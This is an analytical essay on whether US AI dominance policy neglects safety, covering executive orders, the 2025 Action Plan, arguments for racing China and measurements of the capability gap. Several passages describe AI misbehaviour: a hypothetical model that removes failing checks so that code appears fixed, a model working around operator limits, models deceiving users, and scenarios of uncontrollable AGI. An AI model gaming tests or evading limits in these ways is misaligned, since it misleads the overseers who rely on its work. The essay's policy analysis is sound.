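# National security and AI safety: does a US policy of AI dominance neglect safety?

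## What dominance, national security and AI safety mean

Dominance in artificial intelligence (AI) is the declared aim of United States policy. President Donald Trump announced it on 23 January 2025 in the White House's *Executive Order 14179—Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and gave national security as one of its purposes. He and his officials are mainly concerned about competition from China. They reason that a country that falls behind in AI will eventually face an adversary with better weapons and hackers, and that staying ahead is the surest protection.

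Critics reply that the policy neglects AI safety, the prevention of serious harm from AI systems. Some add that unsafe AI is itself a danger to the country. The practical question is whether a government can try to stay ahead of China in AI and also keep AI safe, or whether pursuing the first aim leads it to neglect the second.

Suppose an American company has trained a new frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models available, and testers find that it sometimes works around limits its operators have set. Repairing the fault would take two months. The nearest Chinese competitor is perhaps four months behind, though nobody is sure. An official could favor releasing the model now to protect the lead, or waiting until the fault is repaired. Most people in the actual debate want both the lead and the repair, so they argue about how long the lead is, how much of it the repair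 would use up, how much harm the fault could do, and how bad it would be for China to get ahead.

Few of them deny that there is a competition. When the administration published its AI plan in July 2025, The Hill reported that outside observers generally thought it was not exaggerating the race or the importance of winning it. One of those observers worked for Wedbush Securities, an investment firm, and so was not entirely disinterested. The disagreement is over what winning consists of and what it protects.

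### Dominance

Dominance here means being decisively ahead of every other country in AI. Section 2 of the January 2025 order commits the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump defined artificial intelligence in the order by reference to an existing statute, but he did not define dominance. He also used "leadership" in the title and opening lines as though it meant the same thing, although a country can lead by a small margin without being dominant.

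The fullest official statement of the aim is the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, which the January order had commissioned. In its preamble, quoted by Computer Weekly, Trump called it a national security imperative to achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, a notice for the legal publication Lawfare, Ford (2025) read the plan as treating AI dominance as a foundation of national security. The official wording is slightly inconsistent, since "sustain" implies that the country already has dominance, while the plan's introduction describes a race to "achieve" it.

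That introduction argues for the aim on the grounds that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a line-by-line commentary by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, shows that dominance could be measured in many ways. The administration wanted the most powerful systems, the most inventive uses of them, and allies who build on American technology. Caleb Withers of CNAS observed that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone may download and modify, were at that time beating American ones in both capability and use. The plan's drafters considered the United States the global leader in models, computing hardware and data-centre construction. Both can be true, because a country may have the best closed model and still lose many of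 the world's programmers to a rival's free one.

Vivek Chilukuri, also of CNAS, argued that foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud companies, and that a public call for dominance gives them another reason to look elsewhere. If he is right, announcing the goal of dominance makes part of it harder to achieve.

Dominance is relative, and this is the property that matters most for the argument about safety. A country can gain ground by speeding up or by slowing others down. The Action Plan provides for both, with faster construction at home and tighter controls on the export of chips and chip-making equipment to adversaries. But a country's relative position is not a measure of how well protected anyone is. If American and Chinese systems both become twice as likely to cause a disaster, the American lead does not change.

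### National security and economic competitiveness

National security is the protection of a country's people, territory and institutions from serious harm. Governments think first of harm from hostile states, but most current usage also includes terrorism, epidemics and the failure of vital infrastructure. How secure a country is depends on what could happen to it and how likely that is, and being ahead of rivals is only one factor.

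Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. In the early 1960s the United States had several times as many as the Soviet Union, yet it was vulnerable to destruction in a way it had not been in 1945. The lead may still have been worth having, since the United States might have been even worse off with fewer weapons than its rival. But looking only at the lead would miss this new vulnerability, which was the most important change in American security in those years.

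Economic competitiveness is the ability of a country's firms to sell their products at home and abroad, attract investment and raise productivity. It helps pay for national security. The two can also conflict, most obviously when a company wants to sell advanced technology to a buyer who may pass it on to an adversary. Trump's officials acknowledged this conflict in the plan, writing that government and industry must together "appropriately balance" the spread of American AI against national security concerns.

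Official documents don't always keep these ideas separate. The introduction to the plan says the winner will gain "economic and military benefits", while the corresponding sentence on the government's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, says "economic and security benefits". Military strength is often a good means to security, but replacing "military" with "security" assumes that military strength will bring security.

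### AI safety, AI security and alignment

AI safety covers serious harm from accidents, misuse and loss of control. In an accident, for example, a system controlling equipment might fail in conditions its designers did not foresee. Misuse means using AI for attacks, crime or weapons. Loss of control means that a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it.

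AI security is narrower than AI safety. It means protecting AI systems from attack and theft, and protecting the country from attacks that use AI. The two overlap when people misuse AI. For example, a cyberattack carried out with a frontier model is a failure of both safety and security. Accidents that involve no attacker fall under safety alone, and loss of control is usually placed there too.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the objectives its developers and operators intend. It is a property of the system, whereas safety and security concern what happens around it. The same kind of misalignment that is a nuisance in a chess program is a public danger in a system with access to a power grid.

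All three notions have some place in the Action Plan, though not an equal one. Its introduction ends with a duty to prevent the misuse or theft of American technology "as well as monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks". Prevention, in other words, is for the thief and the attacker, and the rest gets watched. The main text, available in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archived copy in a database of AI policy documents, is more specific:

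- CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, is to evaluate frontier models for risks such as cyberattack and the making of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.
- Military and intelligence data centres must withstand the most capable state attackers.
- Laboratories with federal research money must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and the government is to enforce this rule rather than trust to voluntary assurances.
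- The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is to run a programme on interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model), control, and robustness against hostile inputs.

The DARPA programme comes closest to alignment. The administration's reason for it is that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and this unpredictability makes it hard to use advanced AI in defence or wherever lives are at stake. The plan therefore includes research that safety advocates want for its own sake, but as a condition of using the technology. The word "alignment" also appears in the plan, but in a proposal to test whether Chinese models agree with Communist Party talking points.

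"Safety" also has another meaning in Washington, which confuses most debate about it. To many in the administration, the word suggests rules about bias and speech. Trump opened the January order by demanding AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and the plan called for NIST, the government's standards institute, to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to AI risk. Those deletions have little to do with whether anyone can stop a system that has escaped its limits, so a critic who counts each of them as a loss of safety in the sense used here is overcounting. A supporter who dismisses the whole subject as censorship ignores the part that concerns national security.

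Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" before "AI safety". "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, as quoted by The Washington Times (2025). This speech is harder to explain as a quarrel about speech rules, because he was setting aside the summits' original subject. They began in Britain in 2023 under the name of AI safety and dealt mainly with the dangers of frontier models. According to RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025), a sympathetic account, Vance added that safety concerns do not "go out the window" but that "focus matters". Read together, the two remarks put safety second, which is a real choice of priorities, though less than his critics often accuse him of.

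### How they come apart

Leading in AI can make a country less secure. Its best model may be able to find weaknesses in the software that runs hospitals and power stations, and a foreign intelligence service that copies the model, or a criminal who pays for access, could use it to attack the country. Widespread use of AI also gives attackers more targets. The administration made a related point in the Action Plan, writing that the risks in American frontier models are probably a preview of what adversaries will soon possess. Seeing these risks early gives the leading country time to prepare, but it also means that the country faces each new hazard first and can't learn from others' mistakes.

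A model can be secure against theft and still misaligned. For example, one might run on military computers that no outsider can reach. In training, it scored well when programs passed their tests, and it learned that altering the tests was sometimes the quickest way to make them pass. When an officer asks it to repair a faulty logistics program, it returns the program with the failing checks removed. The program will break down in use, even though there was no spy or security breach.

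A model can also be aligned with its operator and still do great harm. If it carries out its user's wishes perfectly, it will write extortion software for a user who wants it. Developers try to prevent this by training models to refuse, so that the developer's intentions override the user's when the two conflict. This leaves open the question of whose intentions should count, which becomes delicate when the user is a government.

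Some measures serve dominance, national security and AI safety alike. Securing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, protects the lead over rivals and keeps the model away from criminals. Hardly anyone in the debate objects to that. People disagree about measures that require a developer to give up substantial time, money or capability. A two-month delay to repair a misaligned model, for example, directly shortens the lead.

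### Three claims that critics run together

The claim that a dominance policy is bad for safety can mean at least three things, and people often present evidence for one as if it supported another.

The mildest charge is that the policy neglects safety, meaning that the government does less about the dangers of AI than their size warrants. Judging this requires some standard of what would be enough. The January 2025 order offers the charge some support, since the word "safe" occurs in it only once, in the title of an order by Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, whose results Trump was telling officials to review. The Action Plan is evidence against the charge, at least as a statement of intent, because it includes a testing programme and screening of DNA orders. Finding out whether agencies then carried out those intentions requires evidence of what they did, beyond the documents themselves.

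A stronger charge is that the policy makes AI systems more dangerous than they would have been without it. Supporting this charge requires identifying a cause, such as officials removing a rule that had been working, or talk of a race leading companies to cut their testing short. It also requires a comparison, and the answer may differ depending on whether the alternative is Biden's policy continued or no federal policy at all. Evidence of neglect is not enough to establish the charge, because companies may do the safety work without government involvement. A government that does not neglect safety could still leave the public worse off on balance if it spends generously on safety research but urges firms to release their models sooner.

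The most ambitious claim is that the policy damages national security by making AI less safe, and so defeats its own purpose. This is true only if the security lost through less safe systems exceeds the security gained through a longer lead. Someone could accept that the race makes accidents more likely and still favour it because they think a Chinese lead would be worse. Defenders of dominance often answer the charge of neglect this way, but the argument does not address the complaint that an easy precaution was not taken. Critics who show only that it was not taken, however, have not shown that the country is less secure.

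### The main events

- **20 January 2025.** Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, one of 78 orders and memoranda that he cancelled in a single document, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).
- **23 January 2025.** He made global AI dominance US policy and told officials to suspend, revise or rescind anything done under Biden's order that stood in its way.
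- **11 February 2025.** Vance spoke in Paris, where the United States stayed out of a joint statement that, as the Associated Press (2025) reported, more than 60 nations had signed.
- **23 July 2025.** The administration published the AI Action Plan.
- **11 December 2025.** Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to a summary by the law firm Lathrop GPM.
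- **January 2026.** The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, issued a new strategy for military AI.
- **2 June 2026.** Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity under which developers may, if they choose, give the government access to frontier models before release.
- **29 September 2026.** Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits, and the same day he ordered federal agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence".
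- **4 October 2026.** Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force, as Gizmodo reported.

Trump revoked Biden's AI safety order but kept a related security measure. Biden's order had also amended a 2015 order that declared a national emergency over malicious foreign cyber activity. When Trump notified Congress in March 2025 that Biden's order had been revoked, he explicitly stated that the cyber emergency remained in effect.

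### "Super intelligence"

Since the end of September 2026, American officials have used "superintelligence" to mean AI of any kind. In AI research, the word normally means a system far beyond human ability across nearly every field. The text of Donald Trump's order, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives "Super Intelligence" and "SI" the meaning that federal statute already gives to "artificial intelligence". That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people, and is broad enough to include a spam filter.

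Trump had suggested the change a week earlier, in his address to the UN General Assembly on 22 September. He argued that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, a report by the government technology news site MeriTalk. Hindustan Times said the change was meant to win over a sceptical public, and cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI.

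The order has little legal effect. Arnold & Porter advised clients in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that it changes no statute, puts no duty on private parties and carries no penalty. On 8 October, however, Trump posted that the White House regards people who still say "artificial intelligence" as "THE ENEMY". Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old words, but new official documents use the new ones, and CAISI has become CAISSI.

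The definition may not last. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to draft a statutory definition of super intelligence that reflects the capabilities of today's frontier systems, and to advise whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. Only Congress can enact a new definition. Arnold & Porter pointed out that a narrower one would change which technologies are covered by every law that relies on the present wording. Until Congress acts, officials who promise American dominance in super intelligence are repeating the promise of the January 2025 order, and when they discuss the safety of super intelligence, they do not necessarily mean machines more intelligent than the people who made them.

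## The argument that staying ahead is the best protection

Supporters of dominance usually begin with China's progress and end by saying that America cannot afford to slow down. Several steps lie between, and people in the debate often talk past each other because they have different ones in mind. At its strongest, the argument against a safety rule has five premises:

1. Rival countries will go on developing AI whatever the United States does.
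2. The country that leads in AI gains large security advantages.
3. The United States can keep a lead once it has one.
4. Safety rules cost speed.
5. The security lost through lower speed exceeds the security gained through lower risk.

If all five are true, the United States should not impose the rule. This conclusion is compatible with measures that don't slow development, such as guarding model weights, and with public spending on safety research. But it counts against voluntary precautions as much as legal ones, since a delay has the same effect whether a regulator or the company's own engineers asked for it. Yet hardly anyone in the administration says that companies should skip their own tests.

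The first four premises are about what the country would lose by slowing down, and only the fifth is about the danger of the systems themselves. Someone can therefore believe that China is racing, that the lead is valuable and that rules are slow, and still want the rule because they think the danger is greater than the loss.

The conclusion changes depending on which premise fails. If rivals would slow down when the United States did, the country could adopt the rule and keep its lead. If leading brings little security, the lead may still be worth having, but for economic reasons. If nobody can keep a lead, speed gives only a few months of advantage, which matter only if the country can do something lasting with them. If the rule doesn't slow the country down, the argument gives no reason to oppose it. If only the fifth premise fails, the rule is worth the lost speed.

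In the earlier example of the faulty model, the argument justifies skipping the two-month repair only if two extra months of lead would protect the country more than the repair would, and the fact that China is competing isn't enough to establish that.

### Officials and companies

Vance asserted the fourth premise in his Paris speech of February 2025. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes his warning that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Scott Kupor, vice chair of the new Super Intelligence Force, stated the first premise on CNBC on 12 October 2026. According to MeriTalk, he said there is "no magical kill switch", meaning that adversaries would carry on if America slowed down.

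Trump supplied the second premise when he was asked in September 2026 whether he would support slowing AI development. He refused because of China, according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026), and said, "Whoever wins AI wins." He is also confident of the third premise. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his assurance that the United States is leading China "and will continue to do so".

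Jay Clayton, who chairs the Force, combined the first two. In a 30 September interview, reported in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he called super intelligence "a national security issue" and said backing away while other countries developed it would be poor strategy. After the Force's first meeting, he added Russia, Iran and North Korea to the list of competitors. "We need to stay ahead of them," he said, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

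The big developers had made similar points in March 2025, when the administration asked for comments on its planned AI strategy. Abiri collected their submissions. OpenAI described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". Anthropic endorsed strengthening American dominance and asked for fewer barriers to deployment, but also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

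None of these statements contains an argument for the fifth premise. The closest comes from the advisers and executives who have pressed Trump not to regulate, including the investor David Sacks, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. In October 2026, Hindustan Times listed their reasons, which included the fear of falling behind China and the belief that existential risks are exaggerated. That belief matters because the smaller the danger, the less a safety rule can achieve. But it is a claim about the technology, so facts about China cannot support it.

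Officials also do not say that speed should always win. Kupor said that companies must test their products before release, and that the government should be able to check their claims. Clayton compared the task to early aviation, in which, he said, the government promoted "both aviation and safety at the same time". The comparison helps his critics more than him, because American aviation developed under compulsory licences for pilots and certificates for aircraft. In 1996, after the ValuJet crash, Congress also removed the promotion of air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration's duties because it conflicted with safety.

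### A lead as a reserve of time

A weaker version of the argument is easier to defend. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made it in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and speed it up so much that developers would have very little time to solve the hardest alignment problems. A country with a two-year lead could stop for six months at that point and still finish first, which a country with a two-month lead could not do.

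On this view, a lead is worth having partly because the country that holds it can later give some of it up to make AI safer. Aschenbrenner wanted what The News International calls a "sprint to superintelligence", and he did not doubt that whoever got there first would have a decisive military advantage. But he also accepted that safety would at some stage be worth more than speed, which the strongest form of the argument denies. He could consistently favour tight security at American laboratories now and a long delay later. He thought the security was urgent because a lead that China could steal would not give the US time to slow down.

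Others in government and industry share this view. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as skilled people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, say a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI first. Amodei has since called for the industry to slow down, but only as far as it can without letting China catch up.

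A lead held in reserve helps only if someone decides to use it. If a month of lead becomes more valuable as systems become more powerful, then stopping will mean giving up the most when it is most needed, and every argument against a delay today will be stronger then. The leader must also know roughly how far ahead it is, or it will be afraid to give up any of its lead. A policy of sustaining and enhancing dominance leaves no obvious occasion for doing so.

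Still, the weaker version gives a fair test of anyone who says America must win to make AI safe. They should be able to say what they would do with the time gained by staying ahead.

### Abiri's reply

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, has written one of the most thorough critiques of this argument. He coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for abandoning safety oversight in the belief that speed will bring security, a plan he sums up as "win first, tidy up later". He grants his opponents' premise that there is an arms race and asks whether, even then, deregulation would make a country more secure.

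In his view, the plan depends on three assumptions: that a burst of speed will produce a durable lead, that oversight slows development enough that removing it yields a real gain in speed, and that reaching the frontier first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away. The first two correspond to premises 3 and 4 above, and the third combines premises 2 and 5. He does not address premise 1.

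His strongest argument concerns whether a lead can last. Those who want to "win first" assume that at some point one side will have won and can turn to other things, but he cites a public ranking on which the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about nine per cent to two in thirteen months. Anyone who wants to regulate after victory has to explain why the fear of being overtaken would not remain the following year.

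But Abiri's evidence that the American lead is short is also evidence that one country's rules achieve less than he hopes. If Chinese developers can match an American model within months and give theirs away, an American rule can delay a dangerous capability but can't prevent it. He would answer that governments must act together, and he may be right, but joint action depends on China's willingness to cooperate, which is the subject he set aside.

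His case against drag is much weaker. Little of his evidence is about frontier AI, and some of it makes the wrong comparison. He reports that the British financial regulator's "sandbox", a supervised trial scheme for new products, shortened authorisation by 40%, and that the median time the US drug regulator took to review a new medicine fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to about 9.9 months in recent years. Both figures compare fast regulation with slow regulation. They show that a government can speed up its procedures, but a supporter of dominance would say that having no procedure at all is faster still.

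Abiri also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main driver of growth in digital assets such as cryptocurrency, but this is weak evidence about training AI models. His most relevant example counts against his argument. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while they completed a compulsory security assessment. This shows, as Abiri says, that China is no "wild west", but six months is a long time in AI, and American companies say they fear this kind of delay. He establishes only that the burden of regulation depends on the rule. He concedes that badly designed rules can be expensive, and that American banks pay more than $50 billion a year to comply with the reforms that followed the financial crisis.

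For the third assumption, Abiri borrows a timetable from Amodei's July 2023 Senate testimony. He argues that in the near term deregulation helps foreign propagandists and hackers, in the medium term (one to three years) it lets knowledge of biological weapons spread, and in the long term it leads countries to deploy AGI they cannot control.

The near-term threats are real. In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down share prices. But the remedies he discusses are labels that record where an image came from, disclosure of how social media algorithms work, and liability for platforms. These rules apply to publishers of content, so a government could adopt or reject all of them without changing how quickly frontier models are developed. They therefore don't test the trade-off he set out to examine.

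His medium-term argument is stronger, because screening DNA orders and testing models before release are precautions against a catastrophe that a lead in AI would not prevent. A terrorist with a deadly pathogen is as dangerous to the leading country as to the one in second place. But he goes too far in treating these precautions as sacrificed to the dominance policy, since the Action Plan promised some screening and some testing.

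The long-term argument has the highest stakes and the weakest evidence. Abiri is right that models have already deceived their users and exploited loopholes in experiments. But to argue that this could lead to a world in which nobody can recall a misaligned AGI, he relies heavily on *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. A scenario can show how one event might lead to another, but not how likely the events are. Abiri can also be careless with facts. He writes that the weights of Meta's Llama 3 leaked within days, but the report he cites is about the first LLaMA model in 2023, and Meta itself published the weights of Llama 3.

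Abiri also attributes to his opponents the extreme view that an extra month of speed is worth more than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. Kupor and Clayton have not said this. If they believe only that some rules weaken security more than they strengthen it, he has refuted a position they don't hold, and each rule has to be argued separately.

### Whether rivals will go on regardless

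Kupor's claim that adversaries will continue to develop AI is almost certainly true, but it doesn't by itself show that an American delay would be dangerous. A delay is dangerous only if China advances fast enough, and towards a similar enough goal, to gain something important while the United States waits.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, disputed this in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he wrote that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in significant respects remains one. He argued that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that almost everyone who promotes the stronger forms of the story is in the West. He did see a race to AGI, but among companies, most of them American. He added that many people who warn of Chinese dominance stand to gain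 from the investment and permissive rules that follow.

The last point is a fair warning. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing to China date from 2017, when Beijing published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and technology companies soon began citing the rivalry to fend off regulation. Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate appearance included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. But a claim can be true even if the people making it profit from it, and the 2017 plan is evidence that China wanted to lead in AI.

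Chinese leaders have used the language of competition. In speeches that Abiri quotes, Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he urged them to master advanced chips and basic software, while also warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Investment has followed, with the Bank of China alone announcing 1 trillion yuan. These speeches and investments do not amount to a declared race for superintelligence in the researchers' sense, and would fit equally well with a plan to become self-sufficient and use AI in factories and government offices. Abiri and Ó hÉigeartaigh agree about American policy but differ on China, since Abiri thinks that Beijing has also been trimming its rules to move faster. His example is China's July 2023 regulations for generative AI, from which the drafters had dropped a general licensing requirement.

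Those regulations also show that, contrary to a common American assumption, Beijing will slow its own companies down for reasons it considers important. In January 2025 Sacks wrote that Biden's AI order had hampered American companies without anyone asking whether China would do the same, and added "Obviously not." By then China had required security assessments of public chatbots for well over a year. Much of what its officials check for is political content, however, so the rules are poor evidence that Beijing cares about loss of control.

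By the autumn of 2026, Trump's stated wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" set him apart even from Xi, as Gold (2026) pointed out in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*. Beijing, however, distrusts American talk of safety. The News International reported that Chinese state media had accused Amodei, who wants to block chip exports to China, of following a "cold war playbook". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the paper that the link between export controls and safety has made China reluctant to discuss either one separately.

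Supporters of dominance reasonably reply that intentions can change and nobody can verify them. China's leaders make decisions in private. A programme to spread AI through the economy needs many of the same chips, data centres and engineers as a programme to build superintelligence, so a government could switch from one to the other before foreigners noticed. A prudent American official would plan for what China could do as well as for what it says it will do.

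American conduct, however, could change Chinese intentions. Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and fear that the United States will provoke it into doing so. Contributors to *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, share the concern. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* summarised their argument that describing AI development as an arms race can bring one about, whether or not the description was accurate at first. Planning for the worst is sensible when the plan has no effect on the other side, but a US plan to stay ahead probably does affect China, though nobody has measured how much.

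The first premise has another gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that catching up with the frontier is easier than pushing it forward, because a follower can learn from the leader. To the extent that Chinese laboratories advance by imitating American ones, an American delay slows them too, so a two-month delay shortens the American lead by less than two months. This applies even more to Russia, Iran and North Korea. They will surely carry on, but if they obtain a frontier model soon, they will most likely have downloaded or stolen it, and faster American development does nothing to stop that.

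### What being first is worth

Aschenbrenner illustrated the second premise with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons perhaps twenty or thirty years ahead of Iraq's destroyed one of the world's largest armies with very few losses of its own. He reasoned that if AI compressed decades of military research into a few years, a small lead in AI could become a lead of decades in weapons.

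Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts fear a superintelligent system might take away an enemy's ability to retaliate, either by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by creating an impenetrable missile defence. They also report that James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Other scholars expect spies to make any advantage brief. Even a brilliant design also has to go through procurement, production and training, which all move more slowly than software, before it changes a battle.

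The history of weapons gives the doubters some support. Britain introduced the tank in 1916, but Germany got the most out of tanks in 1940, because it had given them radios and built whole divisions around them. Even a monopoly can be worth less than expected. Only the United States had the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949. This may have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but it did not prevent the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin or building its own bomb.

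Some advantages of AI do go to the country that develops it first, most clearly in cybersecurity. The first country with a model that finds hidden flaws in common software can repair its own systems, or break into other people's, before anyone else knows where to look. A few months are enough to do a good deal of either. But better logistics, quicker analysis of intelligence and more productive factories go to whoever adopts the technology widely and uses it well. A country could be half a year behind at the frontier and well ahead in all of these. For these advantages, a two-month delay before a release hardly matters compared with the years that armies and ministries take to change how they work.

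The Action Plan reasonably aims at both invention and adoption, but its supporters tend to defend all of it with reasons that apply only to invention. Being first at the frontier would matter most if Aschenbrenner were right about self-improving AI, since a lead of a few months might then grow instead of shrinking. The leader would also have the least time in that case to find out whether its systems were aligned. Rendall and colleagues point out that a superintelligence that escaped human control might itself take the dominant position the winning state had hoped for. The second premise is therefore most convincing in the scenario where the fifth is hardest to believe.

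## How long a lead lasts and what safety costs

A one-month delay would erase a three-week lead but would hardly matter to a ten-year one. The argument for dominance assumes that the United States can keep a lead and that safety rules slow development, and these two premises therefore have to be tested together.

### Measuring the lead

In April 2026 Stanford's institute for human-centred AI concluded in its annual AI Index (Stanford HAI, 2026) that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". On 1 May CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, put the best Chinese model it had tested eight months behind. Other estimates lie in between. The research group Epoch AI (2026) compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security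 Institute (AISI), compares how well models can hack.

| Who measured | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, March 2026 | The top American and Chinese chatbots, as rated by users' votes | 2.7% |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | American and Chinese models on the combined index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Closed and open-weight models on the same index | 4 months |
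| AISI, mid-2026 | Closed models and two Chinese open-weight models on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | American models and DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | 8 months |

The Stanford figure comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The votes give each model a rating like a chess player's. The Next Web (2026) reported that in March Anthropic's best model was rated 1,503 and ByteDance's 1,464. The 39-point gap is 2.7% of the lower rating, but that percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. By the usual chess formula, the gap means that voters would prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. Fortune (2026) reported a gap of more than 300 points in May 2023, which means they would have preferred it at least 85% of the time. So the models have converged, at least in ways that ordinary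 users notice.

CAISI used harder tasks, kept some of them secret, and estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. It assumed that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro's estimated ability was about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier.

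On the tests DeepSeek picked for its own report, the same model looked only two months behind. It nearly matched the best American model on published maths competitions, but on a private test of rewriting programs in another language it scored 44% against 78%. Questions that have been public for a while tend to end up in training data, so the private test is probably the better guide. Both DeepSeek and CAISI had a stake in the results. CAISI describes itself as part of the effort to advance American leadership, but it chose its tests before seeing the scores.

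A single model's lag can also differ between fields. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about level overall with an American model from December 2025 but matched one from February 2026 in hacking. AISI also found a four-month lag on short hacking tasks. But in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in that simulation than an American model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was new, so AISI's headline range of four to seven months understates its lag.

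Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, shows that a model can rank near the top on a general index and still be far behind the best American models at hacking. It ranked third in the world on one such index in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), and had slipped to ninth by September. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested its hacking ability that same July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it got to step 17 of the network attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It never gained full control of the software under attack in 41 attempts, whereas the best American models did so in about 20.

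Epoch's four-month estimate compares open-weight models with those that stay on their owners' servers, not Chinese models with American ones, though the leading open models now come mostly from Chinese companies. It is a fair guide to how soon a new capability becomes available to everyone, including criminals. The seven-month average is closer to what people mean by the American lead, but it covers more than three years.

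A lead is the time a follower will need to reach the leader's present capability, so nobody can know its length until the follower has caught up. Testers can observe only how long ago the leader had the capability the follower has now. *How far behind are open models?* draws this distinction, and the two measures can differ. On 20 April 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months before. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that pace closing the 7.8-point gap would take between six and seven months.

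By the autumn, analysts disagreed about whether the gap was growing. On 5 October Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record low of 3% on the benchmark LiveBench, down from about 9% in May, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Eleven days later Epoch AI put the top open model six to seven months behind in hacking (*Open-weight models*). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the general lag could grow to nine months, and reported that the best American model scored 65 on another index and the best Chinese model 47. The operators of that index had recently changed their method, which accounts for some of the difference.

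A lead of four to eight months is a reasonable range to plan with. It is much closer to the two-month lead Aschenbrenner feared than to the two-year lead he thought would leave time to stop.

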